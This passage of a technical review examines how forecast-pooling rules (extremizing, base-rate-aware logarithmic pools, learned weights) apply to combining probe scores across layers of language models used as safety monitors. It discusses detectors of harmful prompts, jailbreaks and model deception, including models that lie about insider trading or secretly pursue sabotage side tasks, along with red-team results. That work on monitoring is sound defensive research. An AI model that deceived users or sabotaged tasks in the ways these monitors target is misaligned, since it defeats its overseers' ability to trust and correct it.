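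Satopää and colleagues built a model that covers the cases between these extremes. They represent all the evidence about an event as a pool of small particles, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if their sum is positive. Each forecaster uses a share δ of the pool and states the correct probability given the sum of the particles in that share. Any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their particles in common.

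The best rule then averages the forecasts on a scale similar to log-odds, Φ⁻¹(p), and multiplies the average by

γ √((1 − δ) / (1 − γδ)), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

The formula for γ is the earlier section's formula for the effective number of layers, with N forecasters in place of L layers and the overlap λ in place of the correlation ρ. Suppose six forecasters each use a tenth of the pool and all forecast 60 per cent.

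| Overlap λ | Multiplier | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 67.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 60.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

With no overlap, the multiplier exceeds six because the forecasters together have seen 60 per cent of the pool, so less remains unknown. Most of the effect disappears once they share half their information. At an overlap of 0.9, the average is almost exactly right.

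Satopää and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of 123 world events by 44 people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier forecasting tournament. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The linear pool scored 0.132, the logarithmic pool 0.128 and the partial-information rule 0.123. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency with which the events happened, would have scored 0.152.

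The improvement is small, and it's hard to know how much of it came from modelling overlap. The model assumes a base rate of 50 per cent, but only 23 of the 123 events happened. Extremizing, which pushes forecasts away from 50 per cent, lowers any average that is already below 50 per cent, and this tends to help when most events don't happen. The researchers also note that teams of top forecasters often need little or no extremizing. Their members are well informed and share what they know, so each forecast already contains most of the team's information.

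### Why the base rate matters

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, object that many extremizing rules treat 50 per cent as the neutral point, and they measure extremeness from the base rate instead. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10 per cent of days, so a forecast of 40 per cent there is more extreme than one of 30 per cent, even though it is closer to 50. Each forecast combines the base rate with some evidence, so an average of several forecasts gives the base rate too much weight. Extremizing corrects this by moving the average away from the base rate.

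The logit aggregator has no term for the base rate. A more general form, which Neyman calls the generalized logarithmic pool, includes the base rate p₀. With equal weights it is

logit(p) = logit(p₀) + a × (average of logit(p_ℓ) − logit(p₀))

where logit(p) is short for ln(p/(1 − p)). With a = 1 the base rate cancels out, leaving the ordinary logarithmic pool. With a = L, the rule adds the layers' evidence as if they were conditionally independent.

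For rare events, the two neutral points lead to opposite answers. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are unsafe and every layer gives a particular case a 5 per cent probability of being unsafe.

| Factor a | Pooled probability, measured from 50% | Pooled probability, measured from the 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 22% |

When every layer gives a probability of 5 per cent, five times the base rate of 1 per cent, every layer provides evidence that the case is unsafe. If that evidence is separate, the combined probability should rise. The logit aggregator with a = 2 instead lowers it to well below the base rate. A factor below 1, which a developer might choose out of caution, pulls the probability towards 50 per cent and can nearly quadruple it. In the example with layers at 10, 25 and 70 per cent, a = 2 gives 16 per cent when measured from 50 per cent,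 but 95 per cent when measured from the base rate.

A probe's probabilities reflect the base rate of its training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their dataset so that exactly half of it is labelled as containing a falsehood. For probes trained that way, 50 per cent is the correct neutral point until someone adjusts the output to the rate of unsafe cases in real use. Adjusting an output of 84 per cent to a base rate of 1 per cent gives 5 per cent. Extremizing the 84 per cent with a = 2 and then adjusting gives the correct result of 22 per cent, but adjusting first and then applying the logit aggregator gives 0.28 per cent.

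The order of pooling and adjusting matters for the linear pool as well. If two probes trained on balanced data give 90 and 50 per cent, averaging first and then adjusting to a 1 per cent base rate gives 2.3 per cent, while adjusting first gives 4.7 per cent. The logarithmic pool gives 2.9 per cent in either order.

### When the combined probability should be less extreme

Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that the right answer can be closer to the base rate than the average is. In one of their examples, two experts predict whether a borrower will default. Both start by treating every possible default rate as equally likely, which gives a base rate of 50 per cent, and each then sees the outcomes of two past loans. The first sees two defaults and predicts a 75 per cent chance of default. The second sees one default and predicts 50 per cent, so the average is 62.5 per cent.

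If the experts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the correct forecast is 67 per cent. If they had one loan in common, that loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. In that case there were only three loans, two of which defaulted, and the correct forecast is 60 per cent. The average is then too high because it counts the shared default twice.

The same thing can happen with layers of unequal quality. The two layers in the earlier example have separations of 2 and 1.5 and a within-class correlation of 0.9. If both give 10 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent, the correct combined probability is 4.7 per cent. Every averaging rule returns 10 per cent, and extremizing makes the error worse. The correct probability is lower because the weaker layer's score must be unusually high for its probe to give 10 per cent, and when that score rises more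 than the stronger layer's, shared noise is a likely cause.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their rules on about a million home loans, of which 8.5 per cent defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3 per cent were defective. The forecasters were three machine-learning models trained on the same data, so they resemble a network's layers more closely than a panel of people would. The table shows log scores, where lower is better. A forecast's score is higher the less probability it gave to what happened.

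| Rule | Loans | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Logit aggregator | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Best rule with a base-rate term | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

The best rule moved the average away from the base rate in about 80 per cent of cases and towards it in the rest. But the differences in score are tiny, and the researchers chose the exact shape of their rule using the same held-out scores, which may account for some of its lead over the logit aggregator. The plain average did worse than the best single model on both datasets. That result fits *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, which warns that combining forecasts is unlikely to improve accuracy when they all rely on highly overlapping information.

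### Layers and separate classifiers

For equally good layers in the Gaussian model, the correct factor a equals the effective number of layers, L/(1 + (L − 1)ρ). The five neighbouring layers that Lee and colleagues averaged had an effective number of about 1.02, so a should be about 1.02, which gives nearly the same result as a plain logarithmic pool. The value of 2 that works for human forecasters would be right for five layers only if ρ were about 0.38. Using it on neighbouring layers would count nearly the same evidence twice.

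Extremizing is better suited to combining a probe with a classifier that runs on a different model than with a probe on a neighbouring layer, because the classifier probably shares fewer of the first probe's mistakes. The next table shows the combined probability when two equally good detectors both give 5 per cent and the base rate is 1 per cent.

| Pair of detectors | ρ | Factor a | Combined probability |
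|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring layers | 0.97 | 1.02 | 5.1% |
| Probes on two different models | 0.28 | 1.56 | 12% |
| Conditionally independent detectors | 0 | 2 | 22% |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because the 0.28 that Gorbett and colleagues measured is a correlation between errors, not between scores. Their other results also suggest that a second model's errors are far from independent of the first's. With logistic probes, they found positively correlated errors in all 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. Disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40 per cent of the more accurate probe's errors. Choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation by 0.07 to 0.11 on average but did not eliminate it.

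When a developer has several layers and one separate classifier, it makes more sense to average the layers first and treat the result as one forecaster than to pool them all as equals. Suppose six layers each give 5 per cent and the classifier gives 50 per cent, again at a base rate of 1 per cent. One logarithmic pool of all seven gives 7 per cent, because the classifier has only a seventh of the weight. If the layers are averaged first, and the resulting forecaster and the classifier are equally good and ρ is 0.28, the combined probability is 57 per cent.

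If every case has the same set of scores, extremizing doesn't change how cases rank. The extremizing factor matters when someone reads the result as a probability, and when some cases have more scores than others. For example, if only suspicious conversations go to a second classifier, conversations with two scores have to be comparable with those that have one.

### Covariance intersection as a logarithmic pool

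Averaging log-odds turns out to be closely related to covariance intersection, the cautious rule for merging position estimates. Forecasters can give a whole probability distribution over a quantity, such as the position of a car, instead of one probability. The logarithmic pool of two densities q₁ and q₂ is

q(x) ∝ q₁(x)^ω q₂(x)^(1−ω)

If both densities are Gaussian, then up to a constant, the logarithm of each is −½(x − x_i)ᵀΣ_i⁻¹(x − x_i), and the logarithm of the pool is the weighted average of the two expressions. That average is also quadratic in x, so the pool is Gaussian too. Collecting the terms in x gives the same inverse covariance and mean as covariance intersection. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) lists covariance intersection as one instance of the logarithmic pool, and *Fusion of finite set distributions* (2018) gives the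 same reduction for Gaussians. The pool also works for non-Gaussian distributions.

Both rules avoid double counting because their weights sum to one. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) describes averaging rules in general as avoiding double counting. When the forecasters' observations are conditionally independent, Koliander and colleagues show that the correct rule is to multiply the K densities and divide by the shared prior K − 1 times, so that the prior counts only once. For layers, this rule corresponds to a = L in the generalized logarithmic pool, and covariance intersection corresponds to a = 1.

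The logarithmic pool also limits false alarms, no matter how dependent the layers are, provided that each layer's likelihood ratio is correct. It combines two ratios as Λ₁^ω Λ₂^(1−ω), which is never larger than the weighted average ωΛ₁ + (1 − ω)Λ₂. The pooled ratio therefore has the same false-alarm limit as averaged likelihood ratios, and exceeds 1,000 in at most 0.1 per cent of safe cases. Extremizing removes this protection. With a = 2, two identical layers that each have a ratio of 40 produce a pooled ratio of 1,600.

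### How layers differ from human forecasters

Human forecasters may have read different reports or spoken to different people, whereas probes on one network all work from the same text. Koliander and colleagues make a similar distinction between sensors, which usually collect different data, and machine-learning ensembles, whose members may all process the same data.

Satopää and colleagues criticize an older justification for averaging, which assumes that forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small, independent mistakes. They find this assumption implausible for people. It describes probes fairly well, except that the mistakes of neighbouring layers are far from independent. Averaging across layers is therefore reasonable, even if the gain is small.

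The probes also share a training set. If the safe examples include no chemistry homework, every probe may learn to treat chemistry as a sign of danger. Human experts can share blind spots too, but they rarely learned everything they know from the same few thousand labelled examples. Lichtendahl and colleagues mention that models in general often pick up similar features from their training data.

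Overlap is also harder to define for layers. The partial-information model considers only the information that forecasters actually use, and assumes they use it perfectly. But two layers can contain the same information, and a linear probe may extract much more of it from one than from the other. In the earlier yes/no example, the probe at layer 10 can only return the base rate, although the layer holds everything needed to detect a wrong answer. Averaging its log-odds with those of a later probe that can detect wrong answers would halve the later probe's evidence. A developer should therefore judge overlap from the probes' scores, not from how similar the activations are.

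Averaging can also fail when two scores are useful only in combination. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* proves that averaging beats picking a forecaster at random, but only if the forecasters' signals are substitutes, which roughly means that each signal is less useful to someone who already has the others. Suppose one probe reads only the model's answer and another reads only the true answer. Neither answer alone shows whether the model is wrong, so both probes give the base rate, and so does any average of them.

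Developers can collect more data than people who pool human forecasts. A panel of experts may forecast a particular election only once, which leaves little evidence of how much their information overlaps. A developer can run every probe on thousands of labelled cases and fit the factor a directly. This requires estimating only one number, or two if the base rate also needs correcting, however many layers are averaged.

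## How layer signals are combined in current systems

Current designs range from a plain average, which does not model how layers relate to each other, to small transformers with millions of parameters that process several layers together. The larger designs often score higher, but many also process more tokens or are trained on different data, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the layers.

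### Averages and stacked scores

A plain average of separate probes adds no parameters to the probes. Stacking adds one weight per layer and a constant, so combining five layers takes six extra parameters.

Nordby and colleagues trained probes on 12 models with 0.5 billion to 176 billion parameters. They report that combining layers raised AUROC on two tests from the Liars' Bench collection. The reported gain was 29 per cent on Insider Trading, in which a model lies about having traded on inside information, and 78 per cent on Harm-Pressure Knowledge, which concerns false answers to hazardous questions.

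These are relative gains. Wizwand's *Deception Detection on Liars' Bench Harm-Pressure Knowledge (test)*, a third-party listing of the results, gives an AUROC of 0.51 for a probe at layer 28, 0.87 for an ensemble of three layers and 0.91 for an ensemble of five. The five-layer score is 0.40, or 78 per cent, higher than the single-layer score. On Insider Trading the ensemble reached 0.953, so a gain of 29 per cent implies about 0.74 for the single layer. The listing also gives the method as logistic stacking, so the ensemble isn't a plain average.

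A baseline of 0.51 is barely better than guessing, which makes almost any alternative look good. Some other layer might have detected these lies well by itself, in which case most of the gain came from no longer depending on layer 28. On a related test the same layer was the best choice. Wizwand's *Deception Detection on Liars' Bench Harm-Pressure Choice (test)* gives 0.949 for layer 28 alone and 0.909 for the five-layer ensemble. (The listing shows 4.2 per cent in its column for improvements, but the ensemble is 4.2 per cent worse.)

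The ensemble loses 0.04 on one test and gains 0.40 on the other, so it is still a good choice for a developer who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect. These results support combining layers to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one. That is a weaker claim than saying that five layers together hold much more evidence than the best one.

Nordby and colleagues explain the gains geometrically. They found that the direction separating deceptive from honest outputs rotates gradually from layer to layer. This could explain why a probe's direction doesn't transfer to a distant layer, but rotation by itself adds no evidence. Suppose that layer 21 holds layer 20's vector h, rotated by R. The best direction rotates from w to Rw, and the new score is (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so the two probes give every case the same score even though their directions differ. Whether a second layer helps depends on the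 within-class correlation of the scores, which can't be determined from the angle between the directions.

### A weight for every layer

The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, or MLPM, learns one weight for each layer of the network. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, designed it to detect harmful prompts before the model answers. It works in three steps:

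1. At the last token of the prompt, it takes the output of each layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each token separately.
2. For each layer, it compares the new vector's Mahalanobis distances to the average safe prompt and the average harmful prompt, and turns them into a probability of harm, P_ℓ.
3. It computes σ(Σ w_ℓ P_ℓ), using weights from a regression that penalizes the sum of their absolute values. This penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero.

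The second step is close to the Σ⁻¹δ classifier described earlier, applied to the activations within one layer. The third step is stacking, with 32 weights for a 32-layer model.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues measure performance by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 100. The table shows average F1 on eight collections of prompts when they changed the distance measure and the layers.

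| Distance | Layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Last | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Euclidean | Several | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

With the Mahalanobis distance, using several layers added 0.6 to 3.4 points. Replacing the Euclidean distance with the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer added 5.8 to 10.4 points. Accounting for how activations vary together within one layer therefore helped more than adding other layers.

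The comparison between one layer and several is mostly fair, because both versions use the same training prompts and the same token. Its weakness is that the single layer is always the last, which is often not the best. The largest learned weights went to the middle layers in Mistral, which gained most from the extra layers, and to the final layers in OLMo2, which gained only 0.7 points. We would expect this pattern if much of the gain came from reaching a better layer than the last one, though two models are too few to be sure. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report that a small subset of layers consistently did better than either one layer or all of them, so combining layers probably helps too.

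MLPM is cheap to adapt to a new policy, since it performs competitively with as few as 1,000 training prompts. Its best version, on OLMo2, averaged 90.2, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the strongest guard model in the comparison. (A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to classify content.)

F1 is a poor guide to performance at the very low false-positive rates that monitors need, because harmful prompts are common in these test sets (754 of 1,699 in one of them). Results on harmless prompts are more informative. The Llama 8B version flagged none of the maths or coding problems but almost 4 per cent of the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset, about forty times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also lower recall.

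### How scores change with depth

HERALD, the detector Mohammad describes in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, uses the order of the layers, which stacking ignores. At the last token of the prompt, scores tend to rise steadily from layer to layer if the prompt is harmful, and to stay flat or go up and down if it is harmless. HERALD reduces the sequence of scores to seven numbers, including its slope, its curvature, how consistently it rises and the layer where the rise begins. A neural network with 288 parameters then uses these numbers to classify the prompt.

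In an invented example, a harmful prompt scores 0.2, 1.1 and 2.3 at layers 10, 20 and 30, and a chemistry homework question scores 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6. The averages are 1.2 and 1.5, which wrongly ranks the homework question as more suspicious. Ranking by slope correctly puts the harmful prompt first, because its score rises by an average of 1.05 per ten layers, compared with 0.05 for the homework question.

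The slope is a weighted sum of layer scores. With three evenly spaced layers it equals (s₃₀ − s₁₀)/2, so the early layer has a negative weight and anything that raises all the scores equally cancels out. This subtracts noise as in the earlier two-layer example, but the weights depend on each layer's position instead of an estimated covariance. The slope therefore needs no estimate of ρ, but it works only if harmful prompts score higher at later layers than at earlier ones. A blatantly harmful request that scores high from the start would have a small slope, and the classifier would need its other features to catch it. The scores must also be on a common scale, because vectors that grow longer with depth could make the scores rise even when the prompt is harmless.

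HERALD stores one direction per layer. For a network with 32 layers and d = 4,096, that is 131,072 numbers, or 262 kilobytes. The directions barely changed when Mohammad fitted them on different random parts of the data. Their cosine similarity was above 0.97, where 1 means identical.

HERALD averaged an F1 of 89.3 over eight benchmarks on OLMo2 7B. On adversarial jailbreaks it reached 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the guard models. MLPM averaged 90.2 on the same model, also over eight benchmarks. If both studies used the same benchmarks, the shape of the sequence was no more useful than a weighted sum of the layers.

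### Joining every layer into one vector

The designs described so far reduce each layer to a score and then combine the scores. Cunningham and colleagues instead use early fusion, in which a single linear classifier takes the activations from all layers as input at each token. In a network with 46 layers and d = 4,096, this classifier has 188,416 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

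The probe has to work while the model is still writing, but each training label describes a whole conversation. If an answer becomes harmful halfway through, ordinary training would penalize the probe for giving the harmless first half a low score. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They also give more weight in training to the highest-scoring tokens, so that the probe can score the harmless opening low without much penalty. Leaving out either change made the probe worse.

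The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak conversations, using a threshold that flagged 0.1 per cent of WildChat. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and every version with fewer layers did worse. The training data, the tokens and the refusal rate appear to be the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the extra layers or the extra weights that come with them. A shortage of data probably didn't limit the full probe, because the researchers used about a quarter of their training set and found that more examples didn't help.

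Combining layers helped more here than it did for Lee and colleagues, who raised AUROC by only 0.002 by averaging five neighbouring layers. One possible reason is that the layers here come from the whole network, so their scores may be less correlated. Another is that a joint classifier can learn negative weights and subtract noise that layers share, which an average can't do. Comparing the joint classifier with an average of separate probes on the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

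A joint classifier needs more labels than a small one. Wu and Wei tested this all-layer design on 20 models and found that a simple formula predicts its error, which they define as 1 − AUROC. For true and false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, the formula is

E = E_N + (0.5 − E_N) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)  where E_N = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Here N is the size of the model in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and E_N is the error that remains no matter how many labels are used. For a 7-billion-parameter model, E_N is about 0.10, and the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 100,000.

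The constant 3,400 varies a lot between model families. It is 400 for the newer Qwen3.5 models, so a model of the same size needs about an eighth as many labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error. In all five families that Wu and Wei tested, a probe that reads one layer at the last token approached its own lowest error with fewer labels than the all-layer probe did.

### Adding a separate classifier

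Cunningham and colleagues also combined the probe with a separate language-model classifier, whose scores were less correlated with the probe's than with another language model's. They took a weighted average of the two scores before applying σ:

z = αz_probe + (1 − α)z_classifier

For each pair of classifiers, α was set to the value that let the fewest attacks through on the test set. This makes each combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The bias is probably small, since only one number was tuned per pair, and every pair had the same advantage. Equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and the larger of the two language models tested with it, as they often are when two detectors are about equally good. The result for equal weights is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on tuning.

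The production system averages the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, but only when the probe's score passes a first threshold, as it does for about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The classifier never runs on the rest, so the system can't catch more attacks than the probe does at that threshold. The system refuses roughly one in 110 of the conversations that reach the classifier.

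Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break this system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions. An earlier version, which used two language models and no probe, had five in 569,000 attempts. The new rate is lower (0.005 per thousand attempts against 0.009), but the counts are too small to show that the new system is more robust. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The new system clearly uses less computing power, about an eighth as much as the earlier one.

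Cunningham and colleagues describe different systems in two abstracts of this paper. The abstract on the ICLR conference website covers the earlier system, which reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 and refused 0.036 per cent of production traffic. The abstract in the conference proceedings, like their January 2026 summary, covers the later system, which reduced computation by a factor of 40 and had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. Only the later system combines a probe with a classifier.

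### Selecting neurons

SIREN also joins layers, but first it discards most of each layer's activations. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) average each layer's activations over all tokens and train a linear probe on the result, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero. They then rank the individual activations, or neurons, by the size of their weights and keep the fewest top-ranked neurons that reach a chosen share of the total weight. If five neurons have 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4 per cent of the total and the target is 85 per cent, SIREN keeps the first three.

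Next, it multiplies each layer's remaining activations by a weight based on f_ℓ, the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data:

α_ℓ = (f_ℓ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

SIREN joins the weighted activations of all layers and passes them to a small neural network. On a model with 4 billion parameters, it trains about 14 million.

The formula for α_ℓ depends only on how a layer's F1 score compares with the best and worst scores. If three layers score 84, 85 and 86, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the first layer is excluded although it is almost as good as the others. It would be excluded even if its errors were the least correlated with those of the other layers, which would make it the most useful addition. The exact weights of the remaining layers may matter little, because the neural network can undo them by learning larger weights of its own for the layers that α_ℓ scaled down. Jiao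 and colleagues describe α_ℓ as a prior on layer importance and rely on the network to handle overlap between layers.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same four underlying models. SIREN's average F1 over seven benchmarks was 3.3 to 15 points higher, although the two guard models based on Qwen3 did better on two of the seven. Combining layers may explain the higher average, but so may SIREN's training data. SIREN trained on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, while Jiao and colleagues tested the guard models as their developers had released them. The benchmarks use different definitions of harmful content, and SIREN's training included examples of each.

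On a benchmark of reasoning text that SIREN hadn't trained on, its F1 was still 11.2 points higher on average for the 8-billion-parameter models. This suggests that familiarity with the benchmarks doesn't explain the whole lead, but it doesn't show how much of the lead would remain if SIREN read only one layer.

### Attention over tokens and layers

All the designs so far use the same layer weights for every input. Attention lets the weights depend on the input. For example, a probe might give layer 10 a weight of 0.7 when the input is code and 0.1 when it is ordinary prose.

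Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, do this in two stages. First, they summarize the tokens within each layer as a single vector v_ℓ. Then they combine the layers' vectors into one, which in the simplest form of attention is a weighted sum:

v = Σ α_ℓ(x) v_ℓ

A small trained function of the input x produces the weights α_ℓ(x), which are positive and add up to one. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested direct pooling, which needs no such function, an attention version with about 100,000 parameters, and a larger version with up to 35 million. On safety and sentiment benchmarks, their probes did better than a method that reuses only the model's output scores, and were competitive with much larger models trained for each task. The results held for three language models with different architectures.

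A linear classifier that reads the sum v of the layer vectors applies the same direction w to every layer, since its score is Σ α_ℓ(x)(w·v_ℓ). Stacking the vectors instead lets the classifier use a different direction for each layer. If the useful direction rotates with depth, as Nordby and colleagues found for deception, a single direction will suit some layers poorly. A larger probe can avoid this problem by transforming each layer's vector before adding it to the others.

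Attention can also operate across layers only. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention CLAP, a 2025 method for detecting made-up answers, which applies a small transformer to the layers at a single token position.

### Four designs on the same six layers

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe using the same training data and six layers. For the first two, they trained a separate probe at each layer and averaged the results. One uses linear probes, and the other uses small neural networks with one hidden layer (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). Both read a single token at the end of the text.

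The other two read all the tokens in the last user message and the model's reply. The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe joins the six layers' vectors at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then computes the mean and covariance of those numbers over the tokens, and a linear classifier uses features of both. The axial probe is a small transformer that alternates between attention across tokens and attention across layers.

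All four score each text twice after a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", once with "No" inserted as the model's reply and once with "Yes". They then subtract one score from the other, which removes anything that raises both scores equally. This can cancel some of the noise that layers share without negative weights.

The main test was whether the probes could tell when an agent was working on a secret side task. On the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other in AUROC, except on Kimi K3, an open model, where the two designs that read many tokens were clearly better.

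| Probe | Tokens | How it combines the six layers | Parameters on Kimi K3 | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One | Average of six scores | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP | One | Average of six scores | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| EFC | Final message and reply | Joins the vectors | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
| Axial | Final message and reply | Attention | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

The rise from 0.89 to 0.98 does not measure the benefit of combining layers properly, because all four probes use the same layers and several other things change between the first row and the last.

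Replacing linear probes with MLPs changes only the classifier within each layer, not the tokens or the averaging rule. It raises AUROC by 0.05, which is more than half of the total gain in AUROC. The step accounts for about a third of the total gain when measured by d′² in the Gaussian model. So part of the gap comes from using more flexible classifiers rather than from how the layers are combined.

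A larger number of parameters can't explain the remaining improvement, from 0.94 to 0.98, because EFC has only half as many as the MLPs. But EFC differs from the MLPs both in reading the layers jointly and in reading many tokens instead of one. If evidence of sabotage is spread over the reply, the extra tokens could explain the whole improvement. An early-fusion probe that reads only the last token would test this, as would an average of six separate covariance probes that read all the tokens.

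The results show that attention wasn't necessary. EFC matched the axial probe even though it treats the layers the same way in every case and ignores token order. It also caught the most sabotage of the four on Kimi K3 at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

It is also unclear why only Kimi K3 shows the gap. Of the three largest models, only Kimi K3 keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the text by default. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning for another model, Nemotron-3, the probes that read many tokens had no advantage. On a different test, in which a hint pushes the model to give an answer it doesn't believe, EFC and the axial probe consistently did better than the two averages.

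The next table compares how well these experiments isolate the effect of layers.

| Comparison | Training data | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: fewer layers or all | Same | Same | Increase with the number of layers |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues: last layer or several | Same | Same | Increase with the number of layers |
| Wu and Wei: one layer or all | Same | Different | 3,584 or 100,352 (7B model) |
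| Jiao and colleagues: SIREN or a guard model | Different | Different | 14 million or 4 billion |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: linear or MLP, same layers | Same | Same | 43,014 or 11.0 million |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: MLP or EFC, same layers | Same | Different | 11.0 million or 5.5 million |

Only the first two comparisons change the layers while keeping the data and tokens fixed. Both find that using more than one layer helps, but they concern harmful requests, so their results may not apply to deception. Neither keeps the number of parameters fixed, although a researcher could do so by compressing the joined vector before training the probe. For example, with three layers and d = 4,096, a random projection could reduce the vector from 12,288 numbers to 4,096, giving the probe as many weights as a single-layer one.

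## Learned weights and overfitting

With unlimited data, learned weights do at least as well as equal weights, because the fitting procedure can choose equal weights. With limited data, learned weights can do worse, even when new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Economists noticed this long before anyone trained probes, and most of their explanations also apply to weighting layers.

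### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out which weights minimize the expected squared error of two combined forecasts. For any number of unbiased forecasts, the best weights that sum to one are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecasts' errors and 1 is a list of ones. Up to scale, this is the earlier formula for layers, Σ⁻¹δ, in the case where all layers have the same separation.

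Forecasters have to estimate Σ from past errors, and a plain average often beats the supposedly optimal weights calculated from that estimate. Stock and Watson found this when they combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries, and in 2004 they named it the forecast combination puzzle. In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (2011), Elliott found the same pattern among professional forecasters of US economic growth. He took 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated weights from the first two-thirds of each group's forecasts and tested them on the last third. The estimated weights necessarily did better than the average on the data used to fit them, but the average did better on the later data in more than half of the groups.

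Some of these groups had only 15 forecasts in common, which leaves ten for estimating the weights. Elliott expects estimation to raise the squared error by a fraction of roughly (m − 1)/T, for m forecasts and T observations. With three forecasts and ten observations, that is 20 per cent. A developer with thousands of labelled conversations has much more data for estimating weights, and learned weights have done well in some contests with a lot of data. Wang and colleagues report that in the M4 competition, which had 100,000 time series, a method that learned how to weight nine models had the second-best accuracy, but an equal-weight combination still came third on the yearly series.

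### What it costs to estimate weights

*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. If the best weights are equal, estimating them can only add noise. Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecast errors when setting weights.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show where the noise enters by treating the weights as random. Suppose that two forecasts y₁ and y₂ get weights w and 1 − w, and that w comes from separate data. The variance of the combined forecast is then

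(variance if w were fixed at its average) + Var(w) × Var(y₁ − y₂)

The formula for optimal weights minimizes only the first term, so the total can exceed the variance of the plain average, or even that of a single forecast. If w comes from the same data as the forecasts, the combination can also be biased even if each forecast is unbiased.

They tested this on simulated series, estimating the weight from 30 observations and repeating the experiment a million times. The table shows the error variance of the combined forecast (lower is better).

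| The two forecasts | Equal weights | Weights based on variances only | Weights based on variances and correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Somewhat unequal | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Very unequal | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

In the middle row, the weights in the last column averaged 0.34 and 0.66, so equal weights were clearly not optimal. They still did better than the learned weights, because the gain from using the right weights was smaller than the loss from estimation error. In the bottom row, the gain was large enough to outweigh that loss.

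Ignoring the correlation had almost no effect on performance in this experiment, but it can do more harm when the signals come from layers. In the earlier example with separations of 2 and 1.5 and ρ = 0.9, it made the combination worse than the stronger layer alone.

### Tests that can't detect the difference

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey et al., 2023) argues that part of the puzzle comes from how researchers compare combinations. Researchers usually fit each forecasting model first, then fit the weights with the models held fixed. The paper proves that standard tests of forecast accuracy have little power to distinguish combinations built this way.

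In one simulation, the best weight on the first forecast was 0.25. The simulation used half of each sample to fit the weights and the other half to test whether they beat equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the improvement less than half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" between stacking and averaging is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good.

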